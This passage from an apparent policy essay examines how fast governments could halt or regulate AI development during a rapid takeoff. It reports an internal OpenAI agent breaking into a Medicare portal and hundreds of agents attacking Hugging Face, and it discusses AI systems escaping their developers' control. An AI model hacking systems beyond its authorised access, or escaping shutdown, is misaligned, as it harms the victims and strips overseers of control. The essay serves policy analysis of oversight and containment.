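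Congress could get an earlier result by starting with a ban. The statute could forbid any training run above a stated size until the developer has a licence. The ban would take effect on signature, on May 26, and if companies took six days to comply, they would be complying from June 1, three months after the start. Every large developer, including those whose models posed no problem, would then have to wait for a regulator that had only just opened. The wait would be expensive, and the regulator would come under heavy pressure to approve applications without examining them closely.

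### If the power already exists

A standby power would make the most difference to the internal training run. Suppose Congress had already authorized a cabinet secretary to halt training without notice, and the secretary's lawyers had an order ready. In the March 1 case, detection and decision would still take 17 days, the order one day and the shutdown six, so the company would comply on March 25, day 24. That is two to six weeks sooner than with an emergency statute, and it wouldn't depend on Congress agreeing during the crisis.

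Day 24 is still past the two-week mark. If the company had to report within 72 hours that a model had begun to do AI research largely by itself, and officials needed two days to check the report against a threshold set in advance, the total would fall to 3 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 12 days, and the company would comply on March 13. If it had practised the shutdown and could finish it in one day instead of six, the total would be seven days.

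For a hosted model, a standby power would save almost no time, since a letter is already about as quick as an order. But it would give the order a firmer legal basis and the company a proper appeal. For private infrastructure, a general power to require urgent updates could extend the 50-day estimate to sectors that now have no date.

If a licensing system were already running, a developer would need permission before training, so the government would not have to discover the run and stop it. The system's effect would depend largely on the licence conditions. A licence that allowed a company to train a model of a certain size, but did not cover using the model to do AI research, could leave the most important step unregulated.

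### The time before a government knows

The 17 days allowed for detection and decision may be far too few, because in the best-documented case so far, a government needed three months for detection alone.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took non-public data.

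| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | August 12 at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| Staff notice the email | September 11 | 84 |
| Staff confirm the flaw | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | September 19 | 92 |

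OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs. It took another four weeks to email the agency, and it used an address where members of the public report security flaws. Agency staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. By the time the prime minister's office heard, all three available months had passed.

The harm was small, which partly explains the delay. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and a company would surely notice a hospital shutdown sooner than a stray query to a statistics server. Victims can also raise the alarm. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by OpenAI's agents on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. But when a model quietly speeds up research in its developer's data centre,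 there is no victim to report it.

Reporting laws could have shortened only part of the Medicare delay, because their deadlines begin when the company discovers the incident. The last column shows when a report would have been due if the breach had counted under each law and OpenAI had discovered it on August 12.

| Law | Deadline after discovery | Medicare report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | August 15 |
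| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | August 17 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | August 27 |

Even the 72-hour deadline would have saved only 26 of the 83 days before OpenAI's email. METR lists shorter deadlines for the worst cases: 24 hours in all three states if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and two days in the EU if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. New York's law also refers to a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A company therefore could not safely wait for an internal review to settle every detail before reporting.

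Probably none of these laws would have required a report to Australia. Reports go to state officials under the state laws and to Brussels under the EU's code. California's law also covers only a short list of incidents that happen outside evaluations, according to the news site Mission Local, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the Medicare breach happened during "internal training and evaluation". A California official told legislators in August that even the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

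The state's emergency services office defends the narrow definition by saying the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. It has a point, because an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But a threshold that excludes a mass break-in by runaway agents is too high for a law about losing control of AI. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi (2026) says California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

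Companies may not do what the law already requires. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the allegation. A month earlier, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee had said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, the state's AI safety law.

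### Where orders stop working

American orders work best on American companies. A US agency can block a Chinese developer's access to advanced chips and rented computers, but it cannot make the developer stop training on machines in China. State laws within the US also differ in reach. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit. New York's law therefore covers less, but it may survive a constitutional challenge more easily.

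An order to the original developer cannot recall weights that have already been published. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can download and alter open models, many of them from overseas. An order suspending a closed model can still gain time. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that held, a government that suspended a dangerous closed model on March 7 could expect a downloadable equivalent in early July. By the estimates above, four months is long enough to patch federal networks and critical pipelines, but far too short to set up licensing.

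Concealed internal use is a harder problem because the company itself supplies most of the evidence. California requires risk summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", a phrase that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes from the statute. A model could begin doing research the day after one summary, and a three-month takeoff could finish before the next. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

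A cooperative company can still limit what outsiders learn. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and another research group investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

Employees may be the fastest source of information. California protects staff who handle risk assessment from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and the EU's AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. A single report could cut detection time from months to a day, but someone inside would have to recognise the danger and be willing to risk their career to report it. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will be able to see what is going on.

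When an AI system does not obey its operator, a legal order works only if the people who receive it still control the machines. A court can fine a company or jail its managers, but it cannot punish a model in these ways. In the Hugging Face case, some 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, but OpenAI could still switch them off.

That might be harder with future systems. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems could keep running outside their developers' infrastructure, as persistent networks that are hard to contain. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act would let CISA verify a shutdown by inspecting the site and examining the company's data. That would help if the model were still running in a known data centre. But if copies had spread to rented or hijacked computers, officials would need help from many cloud companies and foreign governments,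 and might not know where to send the next order.

Law can do more before an AI escapes than afterwards. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring developers to run certain tests on networks with no outside connection, and working with data centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs. Both measures rely on ordinary legal duties, which companies can still carry out before an escape.

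### Whether law can matter in a fast takeoff

The timelines support people who doubt that law can keep up. No American licensing system exists, an ordinary rule would take longer than the three months available, and in the Medicare case the government also went three months without knowing that anything had happened. Even a government that acted in time might act badly because it had to hurry. MacAskill points out that if events in the twentieth century had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

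The doubters also argue that law binds the wrong people. An order reaches a developer with a public product, an address in California and a good legal department, but it may miss a foreign laboratory, a user who has already downloaded a model, or a company that keeps quiet. The evidence for this is fairly good. Chinese open models stayed available while Anthropic's were offline, and California's reporting law did not cover the break-ins of summer 2026. An order could even make things worse if only careful developers stop.

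The opposite case is that few organisations can build a frontier model, and they depend on large data centres, most of which officials could find. To slow a takeoff in its first months, a government might need to reach only five companies and the operators of a few dozen sites. The Commerce Department got two models suspended worldwide within hours, and CISA regularly gets agencies to disconnect equipment by the next day. The Federal Trade Commission has also made companies delete models built with illegally collected data, although those settlements followed ordinary investigations and didn't involve frontier systems.

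Supporters of early legislation also point to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required large developers to keep an off switch and hire outside auditors. Wiener, who wrote the bill and so is not a neutral judge, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but nobody can show that an audit would have caught the agents' message board. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged the veto, said they did not regret it. Khanna thinks regulation belongs at the federal level, where Congress has still passed nothing comparable.

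The concentration that makes early orders feasible is also dangerous. MacAskill recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no single group can seize control of advanced AI. That is sensible protection against a coup or a rogue company, but several governments would then have to issue compatible orders at about the same time. Two countries with standby powers might do this within days. If one had to wait for its legislature, developers could move their work to that country.

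Much of the disagreement is about when the government finds out. Under the equation that Chan and colleagues use, a takeoff starts slowly enough to leave time for almost every measure in the table, provided that somebody outside the company is measuring progress. Near the end, only a prepared order to a known company has much chance of taking effect in time. If progress were faster from the start, or if the company hid the early stage, even a good standby law might never be used.

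No government has yet ordered a company to stop an internal model that the company believed would put it permanently ahead. This is the most important case, and nobody knows whether such a company would obey as quickly as Anthropic did over Fable.
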